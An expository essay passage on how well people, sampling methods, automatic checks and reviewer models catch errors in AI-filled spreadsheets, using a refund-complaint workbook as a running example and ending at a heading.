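People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

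Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The effect can be very large for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

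Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people can still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they want more evidence before reporting a target. This shift was large, averaging about 1.8 standard deviations, though it may be somewhat exaggerated because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering thoughts.

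I expect some of this to carry over to spreadsheets, but the numbers can't be transferred directly, because spotting a gun in a picture is a different task from judging a refund claim. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which a reviewer of column F never learns. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count doubtful cases as targets. A reviewer who did that would miss fewer wrong labels but reject more correct ones.

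One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to scans of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each kind. Planting absurd amounts in column E would probably make a clerk better at finding absurd amounts, but do little to help the clerk find wrong amounts that look plausible.

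### People checking AI output

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a survey of 1,503 Americans by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), many respondents reported comparing AI answers with other online sources. Neither result measures how many errors these people catch.

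Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, using a task very close to checking columns E and F. A model had filled in a table with facts from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers so that 30% were wrong on average, and 162 people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a second AI.

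The three groups had similar overall accuracy, 81% to 86%, but this hides a big difference. From the overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, one can calculate approximately how each group treated wrong and right answers:

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
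| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People who saw an AI explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers, yet they were as confident in their judgments as people who saw none. The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, although its explanations sometimes included objections to wrong ones. A model with neutral instructions might mislead people less.

The other two groups' rates may be too optimistic for office work. The researchers dropped results where people had not opened the supporting material, which a tired clerk will sometimes skip. With 30% of answers wrong, errors were also common enough to keep people suspicious. These were again seeded errors that a model had invented on request, and some were easy to refute, like a study moved from Scotland to Canada. But the participants were members of the public paid $12 an hour, and a clerk who knows the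 refund rules might do better.

Human review of medical notes can work well, but it is uneven. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Unedited notes may have been good already, but differences this large suggest that some doctors read much more critically than others.

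### Reading the example workbook

An inspector needs to read an ordinary formula carefully only once, even if it is copied down 1,000 rows. If the logic is right in the first row and the references shift correctly, it is right in every row.

That doesn't work for a model call, because a correct prompt does not guarantee a correct answer. A Fagan team could inspect the prompts for calls A, B and C and the SUMIF formula in H1 in a few minutes, and might well notice that call B's prompt omits the 30-day rule. But the cell contains no steps that an inspector could follow from the complaint to the label, so the reviewer has to judge every complaint afresh.

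At 46 seconds per answer, reading all 2,000 answers from calls A and B once would take about 25 hours. A reviewer would be faster if they read each complaint once and then judged both answers.

Suppose calls A and B are each wrong in 2% of rows, which makes 40 wrong answers. The number left depends on how many one reader finds, and on how unevenly the difficulty is spread. The figures for two readings assume that the readers work separately and that somebody corrects every error that either of them finds:

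| Detection by one reader | Errors left after one reading | After two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every error | 16 | 6 |
| 63% on average, with a quarter of the errors hard (12%) and the rest easy (80%) | 15 | 9 |
| 37% on average, as uneven as in Anderson's experiment | 25 | 18 |
| 41% for every error, as with an AI explanation | 24 | 14 |

I would give the second row the most weight. Ambiguous complaints are hard for everyone, so a second reader will often accept the same wrong label as the first.

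The table doesn't show that reviewers also reject correct answers, as call D did when it corrected call B's labels. A reviewer with the full-article group's rates would catch about 15 of the 20 wrong labels in column F but also reject about 90 of the 980 right ones. If the company reversed every rejected label, the column would go from 20 errors to about 95.

The company could have a second person look at the rejected rows and change a label only if both people agree. At the same rates, and if the two judge independently, this corrects 11 wrong labels and makes 8 correct ones wrong. The number of errors falls only from 20 to 17, a small gain for so much reading. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer correct labels once they saw how rarely call B was wrong, but they would also miss more wrong ones because of the low-prevalence effect.

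The result also depends on what the reviewers compare the labels with. If call B's prompt leaves out the 30-day rule and the reviewers use that prompt as their instructions, they will approve all 100 or so labels that break the rule, however carefully they read. If they use the company's refund policy instead, they will see the same mistake repeatedly, and someone will probably check the prompt. After correcting it, the company has to rerun call B on every row, which may change some labels the reviewers had already approved.

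## What checking a sample can show

Reading all 2,000 answers from calls A and B takes about 25 hours and still misses some errors. If a clerk reads 150 rows instead, the company can learn a good deal about how often the calls go wrong, but almost nothing about any particular unread row.

Aurigemma and Panko distinguish inspections from audits. An *inspection* tries to find every error. An *audit* samples cases so that the auditor can form an opinion of how well a process is controlled. By these definitions, most published spreadsheet "audits" were inspections.

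The engineers who developed industrial sampling accepted the same limit. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, write that their method is for cases where nobody needs to be sure that every piece is good, and that a vital characteristic may need a check on every piece. In the example workbook, the reserve in H2 and the refund rules in J2 are vital in this sense. Each is a single cell, so somebody should read both.

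### No errors in *n* checks

Suppose a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen rows, never overlooks an error, and finds none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would give a clean sample no more than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the rate at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

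*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for *n* above 30 and credits it to Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

The "95% confidence" in this limit means that a process with an error rate above the limit would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this column's error rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the reviewer knew beforehand.

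To rule out an error rate of 2%, the rule asks for 150 clean rows. The example workbook needs slightly fewer, because it has only 1,000 rows and the reviewer never draws the same one twice. If *D* rows are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* misses all of them is C(1000 − *D*, *n*) / C(1000, *n*). Setting this to at most 5% gives:

| To rule out this many wrong rows or more | Clean rows needed |
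|---|---|
| 20 | 138 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

For a single wrong row, the formula reduces to 1 − *n*/1000, so the reviewer has to read 950 rows to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling saves a company most of the work if it can accept 19 wrong labels, but almost none if it can't accept even one.

Once a column is large, its exact size has little effect on how many rows need checking. Ruling out a 2% error rate takes a sample of 138 error-free rows from a column of 1,000, 148 from a column of 10,000 and 149 from a column of a million. Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, likewise describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations.

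If column F has 20 wrong labels, a sample of 138 will contain about three of them on average. When the sample contains errors, the reviewer has to use a higher limit on the error rate, about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two. With two errors in 150 rows, the error rate could be as high as about 4.2%.

### When one wrong row is enough

A reviewer who checks 300 rows and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That isn't enough for the company to promise a regulator that every label will be right when it runs the same calls on 1,000 new complaints. If the true rate is just under 1%, at least one label will almost certainly be wrong. Even if the rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one wrong label is 63%.

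Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.005%, and certifying that rate would take about 58,000 checks with no errors. The total in H1 needs far fewer checks because a few wrong labels barely change it, so the 300 clean rows can be good evidence about the total even though they are nearly worthless as evidence for the promise.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole column

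*Acceptance sampling* uses a sample to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, called a lot. Dodge and Romig developed it for the Bell telephone system in the 1920s. In their simplest plan, the inspector checks *n* pieces and accepts the lot if at most *c* are defective. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones.

Two mistakes are possible. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a lot that is as bad as the worst the buyer will tolerate. The *producer's risk* is the chance that a lot of the usual, good quality fails. An *operating characteristic curve* shows both, because it gives the chance of acceptance for every possible share of defects. If the lot is large compared with the sample, that chance is

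sum over *d* from 0 to *c* of C(*n*, *d*) × *p*ᵈ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

One of the examples that Dodge and Romig work through has exactly 1,000 pieces, so it fits column F. The buyer tolerates at most 3% defects and accepts a consumer's risk of 10%. These are points on the curves of two of their plans, calculated for a column of 1,000 labels:

| Wrong labels in the column | Chance of acceptance: 75 rows, no errors allowed | Chance of acceptance: 170 rows, up to two errors allowed |
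|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 96% |
| 10 | 46% | 77% |
| 20 | 21% | 31% |
| 30 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.5% |

The two plans are equally strict about a column with 30 wrong labels, but the one with the smaller sample rejects many good columns, so it requires more checking overall. For a process that normally produces 0.45% defects, Dodge and Romig calculate an average of 340 checks per lot with the sample of 75, because more than a quarter of lots fail and need a full check. With the sample of 170, the average is 205. When a few errors are normal, requiring a sample with no errors therefore often increases the total number of checks.

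The current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, whose third edition replaced the 1999 version in January 2026. It explains how to construct a curve for each plan but no longer prints the curves. According to ISO, the standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so it covers labelled complaints.

The ISO plans are meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process. *Switching rules* tighten the inspection when quality falls and relax it when quality stays good, and the new edition adds a procedure for skipping some lots. A company that labels complaints every month could use these plans. It would need separate records for calls A and B, because ISO requires users to treat different processes separately.

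### Sampling pounds instead of rows

Financial auditors use the same reasoning. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), gives an example where the auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control, such as a required signature. If 60 sampled items show no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a rate above 5% is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3/60 is 5%. With two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

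Counting rows is a poor way to check a total, though. If call A turns a £1,200 claim into £12,000, a random sample of 60 rows has only a 6% chance of including that claim.

*Monetary-unit sampling* solves this by drawing pounds instead of rows. The auditor treats the £120,000 in H1 as a line of single pounds, claim after claim, picks a random starting point in the first £2,000, and takes every 2,000th pound from there. The auditor then checks the claims that contain these 60 pounds. A £40 claim has a 2% chance of selection and a £200 claim a 10% chance. Any claim of £2,000 or more is certain to be selected, so the auditor would read the £12,000 claim.

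If all 60 claims are right, the rule of three puts the overstatement of H1 below roughly 5%, or £6,000. The method is poor at detecting understatement. A £2,000 claim that call A recorded as £200 is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. A valid claim that call B labelled "not valid" adds nothing to H1, so this sample can never include it.

The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omissions. For the example workbook, that means drawing a second sample from the roughly 400 complaints that call B rejected.

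The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, also describes *stratification*: dividing the items into groups, often by value, and sampling each group separately. The company could read every claim above £1,000 and a sample of the rest. The result from one group applies only to that group.

### Several checks on one total

A sample is rarely the only protection against a wrong total. The *audit risk model* combines the protections by multiplying their chances of failure:

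audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance of a serious misstatement if there were no controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct it. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's work also misses it. The PCAOB splits detection risk into two factors, one for comparisons and other general tests, and the other for detailed tests such as checking a sample.

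Suppose the company accepts a 5% risk that H1 is more than £6,000 too high and nobody notices. With an inherent risk of 100%, a control risk of 50% and a 30% chance that a comparison with last year's total misses the problem, the sample may fail with probability

0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%

A sample that is allowed to fail a third of the time needs only 22 error-free pounds, while one that has to provide all the assurance needs 59.

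PCAOB says the risk model is not meant as a complete formula. Its weak point is the multiplication, because each factor has to be the chance of missing an error that the earlier checks missed. Suppose the control is a second model call with the same outdated refund rules, and last year's total came from the same prompt. Both checks would then miss the same mistake every time, and the true risk would be 33% instead of 5%. Model calls share mistakes often enough that anyone who uses the risk model this way should justify each factor separately.

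### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two older methods estimate how many errors remain after a check. Aurigemma and Panko credit the first to Mills, who proposed planting errors in a program in 1972. If reviewers find a certain share of the planted errors, they have presumably found the same share of the natural ones:

natural errors in total ≈ natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

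Suppose the company plants 20 wrong labels in a copy of column F. A reviewer finds 15 of them along with 12 natural errors. The estimated total of natural errors is 12 × 20/15 = 16, which leaves four unfound.

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. If the reviewer catches 75% of planted errors but only 48% of natural ones, and finds 12 natural errors, there were about 25 in total and 13 remain. Aurigemma and Panko report that in software the method has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for hard ones. Planting copies of real errors from earlier months would probably help.

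The second method needs no planted errors, only two reviewers who work separately. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, then the second reviewer caught a share *m*/*a* of the first one's errors. Assuming the same share of all errors gives

total errors ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Biologists count fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

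The formula works less well for errors than for fish, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose there are 20 wrong labels, 15 easy to find and five hard, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 12% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 12.6 errors, and 9.7 of these are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 12.6 × 12.6 / 9.7, or about 16.4 errors. Together the reviewers have found 15.5, so they would think about one error was left when there were really between four and five. Most of the hard errors are missing from both lists, and the close agreement between the lists makes the estimate look especially trustworthy.

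### Correcting an average with a few human labels

A company often needs an average or a total and doesn't care which rows are wrong. In that case, a small human-labelled sample can correct the model's answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine *N* items that only the model has labelled with *n* randomly chosen items that a person has labelled too:

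corrected average = (average model label on the *N* items) − (average of model label minus human label on the *n* items)

The first part is precise but may be biased. The second part measures the bias. The 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(*v*/*n* + *u*/*N*)

where *v* is the variance of the difference between model and human labels, and *u* is the variance of the model labels.

Suppose call B, with the 30-day rule missing from its prompt, labels 69% of 10,000 complaints "valid". A clerk labels 200 other complaints from the same period. Call B wrongly labels 22 of these "valid" and 2 "not valid". The bias is (22 − 2)/200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected share of valid complaints is 59%.

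| Method | Estimated share of valid claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 69% | ± 0.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 59% | ± 6.8 points |
| Both, with the correction | 59% | ± 4.7 points |

An estimate from the model's labels alone has the narrowest margin of error, but it is wrong. With the correction, 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 420 would without the model. If call B's only problem were random errors in 2% of rows, the same 200 labels would be as precise as about 1,900, because the clerk and the model would almost always agree.

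Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six real problems and counted how many human or laboratory labels a researcher needed to establish a finding. They needed 189 labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the model. Across the six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by about 15% to 60%. When they treated the model's predictions as true, the resulting intervals missed the right answer.

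If the model is bad, the plain method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. For example, if call B labelled complaints by tossing a coin, the margin would be about 1.4 times as wide. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's labels by how useful they prove to be, down to zero if they are useless. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the correction to surveys in which language models stand in for human respondents, using a small number of real answers to correct many simulated ones.

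Auditors have long made a similar calculation. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds a total overstatement of $3,000, and projects it to $60,000 for all 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace their estimator to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. The FRC says such projections may not be good enough to determine the amount that goes into the accounts. A margin of error at least shows how far off the corrected figure might be.

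The company could correct H1 in this way, using amounts in place of labels, though the wrong labels would remain in column F.

### A reviewer who misses errors

Dodge and Romig assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If a reviewer notices only a share *d* of the errors, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ, and the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*).

If reviewers caught every error, 150 clean rows would rule out an error rate above 2%. At the typical detection rate of 60%, that limit rises to 3.3%. It is 4.9% at the 41% detection rate found among people who read an AI explanation, and 17% for hard errors that reviewers notice 12% of the time. If the clerk uses call B's faulty prompt as the standard, the detection rate for breaches of the 30-day rule is zero, so clean rows are no evidence that such breaches are rare, however many rows the clerk checks.

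The PCAOB uses the term *nonsampling risk* for everything that could still go wrong if the auditor checked every item. The current text says that planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, which seems optimistic given how much human reviewers miss. An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Checking a sample can also produce false alarms. A clerk who rejects 9% of correct labels will report about 12 errors in a sample of 138 correctly labeled rows, so someone has to confirm each reported error before anyone uses the count.

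In prediction-powered inference, the clerk's mistakes affect the correction directly. If the clerk in the example saw call B's labels first and noticed only 41% of the wrong ones, the measured bias would shrink from 10 points to about 4, and the corrected share would be 65% instead of 59%. The clerk should therefore label the complaints without seeing column F.

### Changes and clusters

A checked sample is evidence about the process that produced it. If the company refreshes column F or edits the prompt after the check, or if the provider replaces the model, any new answers have not been sampled. Pasting the labels as plain values before sampling keeps them from changing after the check. For tests of a control over a whole year, the PCAOB recommends a selection method that can draw items from the entire period.

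Prediction-powered inference also requires human labels that nobody has used to improve the prompt. If somebody improves the prompt by studying the 200 human-labelled complaints, call B will do better on those than on the other 10,000, and the measured bias will be too small. The company then needs fresh human labels.

If the reviewer picks rows at random from the column in question, the table of 138 to 950 clean rows is valid even when the errors are clustered. A shared mistake can be easy to detect. If the missing 30-day rule makes 100 of the 1,000 labels wrong, a random sample of 30 rows will include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

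The calculation doesn't hold when the reviewer reads neighbouring rows together. Suppose the 20 wrong labels sit in two blocks of ten, perhaps because the sheet sent ten complaints to the model at a time. A reviewer who reads 14 randomly chosen blocks, or 140 rows, has a 74% chance of missing both bad blocks. If the reviewer instead read 140 rows chosen separately at random, the chance of missing every wrong label would be just under 5%. AUASB advises against block selection because neighbouring items tend to be alike.

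Finding no errors in 300 rows of one builder's column is strong evidence about that column but weak evidence about another builder's, because some builders write much worse prompts than others.

When a sample contains errors, auditors have to ask what caused them. The FRC suggests looking for a common feature, such as a product line or a period, and then checking every item that has it. If two old purchases have wrong labels, the company should check all old purchases. An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" cases, and needs strong evidence that it does not affect the other items. The rule is sensible for model calls too, because people are easily tempted to dismiss a strange answer as a fluke.

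### Why auditors treat deliberate misstatements separately

*The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (IAASB, 2025) distinguishes fraud from error by intent. This revised international standard applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. According to the standard, auditors are more likely to miss a serious misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and procedures that detect error may not detect fraud.

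Accidental errors don't depend on the checking procedure, but a person who wants to deceive can learn the procedure and work around it. If a clerk always checks every twentieth row, a dishonest colleague who knows this can put false claims in the other rows. Selecting rows at random, in a way nobody can predict, removes this advantage, so deliberate errors alone don't invalidate the rule of three.

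Concealment is harder to detect. An employee could write 50 false complaints, each asking for £200. Call A would extract the right amount, call B would apply the rules correctly, and the clerk would detect none of the fraud because every label would match its complaint. The auditor would have to look outside the workbook to find it, for instance by checking whether the customers exist and bought anything. The IAASB requires further investigation whenever something suggests that a document may not be authentic.

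Managers can often override the controls or alter the records themselves, so the IAASB considers their fraud harder to detect than other employees' fraud. Similarly, anyone who can edit J2 could loosen the refund rules before call B runs and restore them before the audit.

One accidental error in 150 rows can be used to estimate the error rate, but one forged complaint suggests that somebody is forging complaints and may have done so where sampling was least likely to catch it. PCAOB therefore expects a broader review after finding fraud than after finding an error, however small the amount.

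## Automatic checks between calls and where to place them

Sampling leaves most of the wrong labels in column F, where they still affect the total. A program can test all 1,000 rows before SUMIF adds them up. Such a test is a *gate*, an automatic check between two nodes that a value has to pass before the next node uses it. Simple gates check only the form of an answer. More complex ones compare the answer with its source or use another model to check it. These can catch more kinds of error, but their results are less reliable.

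### Rules and control totals

A type rule tests whether a cell holds the right kind of value, and a range rule tests whether a number lies within set limits. In the example workbook, `=COUNT(E2:E1001)` should give 1,000. COUNT ignores text such as "200 pounds", so a lower result means that some cells don't hold numbers. The number of cells containing exactly "valid" or "not valid" should also be 1,000. These two counts catch format faults, failed calls and missing answers. A limit of £5,000 per claim would catch the £1,200 claim that call A turned into £12,000. Rules of this kind can't catch the wrong label in F43, or £150 in place of £200, because both are allowed values.

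A *control total* is a figure from a separate source that should match the one in the sheet. Accountants call comparing the two a reconciliation. If the company's email system has received 1,001 complaints and the formula in H1 covers 1,000 rows, somebody has added a complaint below its range. The amounts in column E have no control total, because the complaints are the only record of what the customers want.

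*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how many errors such comparisons catch. Panda changed one number at a time in the accounts of 43 large American companies, then ran a program that checks 15 fixed relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. The program found 52.8% of the errors. It caught every error that made two statements disagree, for instance about net income, but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made little difference, because detection depended mainly on whether the changed number appeared in one of the 15 relationships.

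The program raised no false alarms, partly because Panda had chosen relationships that held exactly in the unchanged accounts. When it checked 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts, because these simplified accounts omitted some items included in their totals.

The Indian accountants' institute (ICAI) publishes a prompt, *FP&A Spreadsheet*, for having a model recalculate totals and look for double counting and wrong signs. An ordinary formula is safer for recalculating totals.

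### Comparing an answer with its source

For call A, a formula can test whether the amount appears in the complaint:

`=ISNUMBER(SEARCH(E2, SUBSTITUTE(D2, ",", "")))`

The check removes the commas from the complaint and looks for the number in what remains. This catches most invented amounts. It also catches an added zero, because "12000" does not occur in "£1200", but it misses a dropped zero, because "200" does occur in "£2000". If the customer asks for £150 for the coat and £50 for delivery, the check passes the wrong answer, 150, and rejects the right one, 200.

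No such formula works for labels, so a gate for column F needs a person or a model.

Where a mechanical comparison is possible, it can beat a model's judgment. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested checks on mathematical statements that models had translated into computer code. On one dataset, a numerical check flagged 41 translations labeled as correct, and experts found real defects in all 41. A model that compared the meaning of the original statements and their translations missed many of the defects that the numerical checks found.

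### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer that flags everything finds every error, so its detection rate means little without its *false alarm rate*, the share of correct answers that it flags. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured both. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three models then reviewed the same 100 solutions without seeing the right answers. Panda also had 14 models look for the planted errors in company accounts, with a checklist of relationships to test. These are some of the results:

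| Reviewer | Task | Errors found | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | its own solutions | 85% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Gemini's solutions | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini's solutions | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | company accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | company accounts | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | company accounts | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | company accounts | 100% | 100% |

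Nine of Panda's 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts. GPT-4.1's arithmetic was usually right. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts did not list the other assets that made up the difference. The checklist encouraged this mistake, so the false alarm rates might be much lower with a different prompt. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) describes the same tendency to report false errors in models that look for bugs in parallel programs. The researchers countered it by telling the model to assume the code was correct unless it found irrefutable evidence of an error.

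Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also too high, because some planted errors had left odd decimals, such as 534.66 in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the numbers, the model found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. But the test included only 43 correct accounts, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Column F has 20 wrong labels and 980 right ones. At Tanveer's rates, self-review would flag 17 of the wrong labels and 343 of the right ones. The reviewer from another company, gpt-oss-20b, would flag 11 wrong labels and about 20 right ones. Its 2% false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm in 52 correct solutions, so the true rate could be as high as 9%. Even at 2%, reversing every label it flagged would increase the number of errors from 20 to about 28.

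Flagging an error also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini revised each rejected solution once. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 59, and the revisions corrected nine wrong answers but made three right answers wrong. In another 15 cases, Gemini repeated its correct answer despite an unjustified rejection, which hid how poor the reviews were. When gpt-oss-20b was the reviewer, it rejected 28 solutions, and the revisions corrected 12 wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. Final accuracy rose from 52% to 58% with self-review and to 64% with gpt-oss-20b, but with 100 problems the difference between the two reviewers could be chance.

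### Models looking for errors in spreadsheets

Detection rates were lower in tests on spreadsheets and financial documents, most of which did not report false alarm rates. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested 20 models on a simple profit calculation with 12 planted errors. Each model found between two and all 12 of them. Many overlooked a price of 50 that should have been 500, which a range rule would have caught. No model detected more than one of four harder errors in formulas about triangles.

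*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used much larger workbooks, with 21 sheets on average, and asked models to find and repair errors without saying where they were. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing and 12% of the workbooks completely. The 50% includes cells that were wrong only because they depended on a wrong cell, so one missed error can count many times. Surprisingly, the model repaired only 18% of the cells in the category for visible error messages such as #REF!, compared with 87% for wrong plus and minus signs.

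Tracelight, which sells a tool for reviewing spreadsheets, planted 480 errors in 80 large Excel spreadsheets. By its count, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37%, GPT-5.5 found 31% and its own tool found 68%. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models that read financial documents generally found fewer than half of the errors. Newer models probably do better on all of these tests. But the low rates come from searching long documents without knowing what kind of error to look for or where, while a gate on column F makes one narrow check on one short complaint.

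### Reviewers that share the generator's blind spots

A reviewer can fail on exactly the answers that the generator got wrong. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to accept. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a reviewer in another model family.

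Tanveer's self-review seems to contradict this, since it found more errors than the outside reviewer did. But it also flagged right answers far more often, and the experiment doesn't separate a general tendency to flag answers from the ability to tell right from wrong. The strength of the generator matters too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted errors more easily in mathematics written by Claude, the weakest of the three, than in the others' work. The few errors a good model makes may therefore be the hardest to catch.

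Changing the model does not help if the reviewer gets call B's faulty prompt. Checking only the rows where several calls disagree does not help either. Kurni (2026) notes in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that calls with the same faulty source can agree on a mistake.

### 346 false numbers in a financial pipeline

The best-known argument for checking early comes from *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a Writer turns these into a short report, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent sees only the text from the one before it.

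Singh and Pawar ran 140 questions through this line and changed two or three numbers in each of the Researcher's outputs, for a total of 346 changed numbers. They shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Then they checked every stage for the false numbers, once with GPT-4o, which had no access to the sources, and once with a program that compared numbers with reference data.

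| Text checked | GPT-4o | Number matcher | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most between the Researcher and the Analyst. A wrong cost figure can easily be checked against a filing, but a growth rate calculated from it can't, because filings don't include that rate. Other models that checked the Researcher's figures without sources found between 51% (Llama-3-70B) and 87% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. They caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high can still look normal for a large company. Singh and Pawar give no false alarm rates for these models.

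A final experiment compared three arrangements, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles. The gates were number matchers placed after each of the first three agents. They flagged false numbers and gave the next agent the correct ones.

| Result | No check | One check at the end | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false number left | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
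| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first gate found 75.4% of the false numbers, and all three together found 76.9%. Of 266 interventions, only one rejected a correct value. The lower quality score comes mainly from gaps in the text. In about a third of the interventions, the false number disappeared but the next agent did not supply the correct one. The quality score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than a correct report with a gap.

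### Whether timing explains the result

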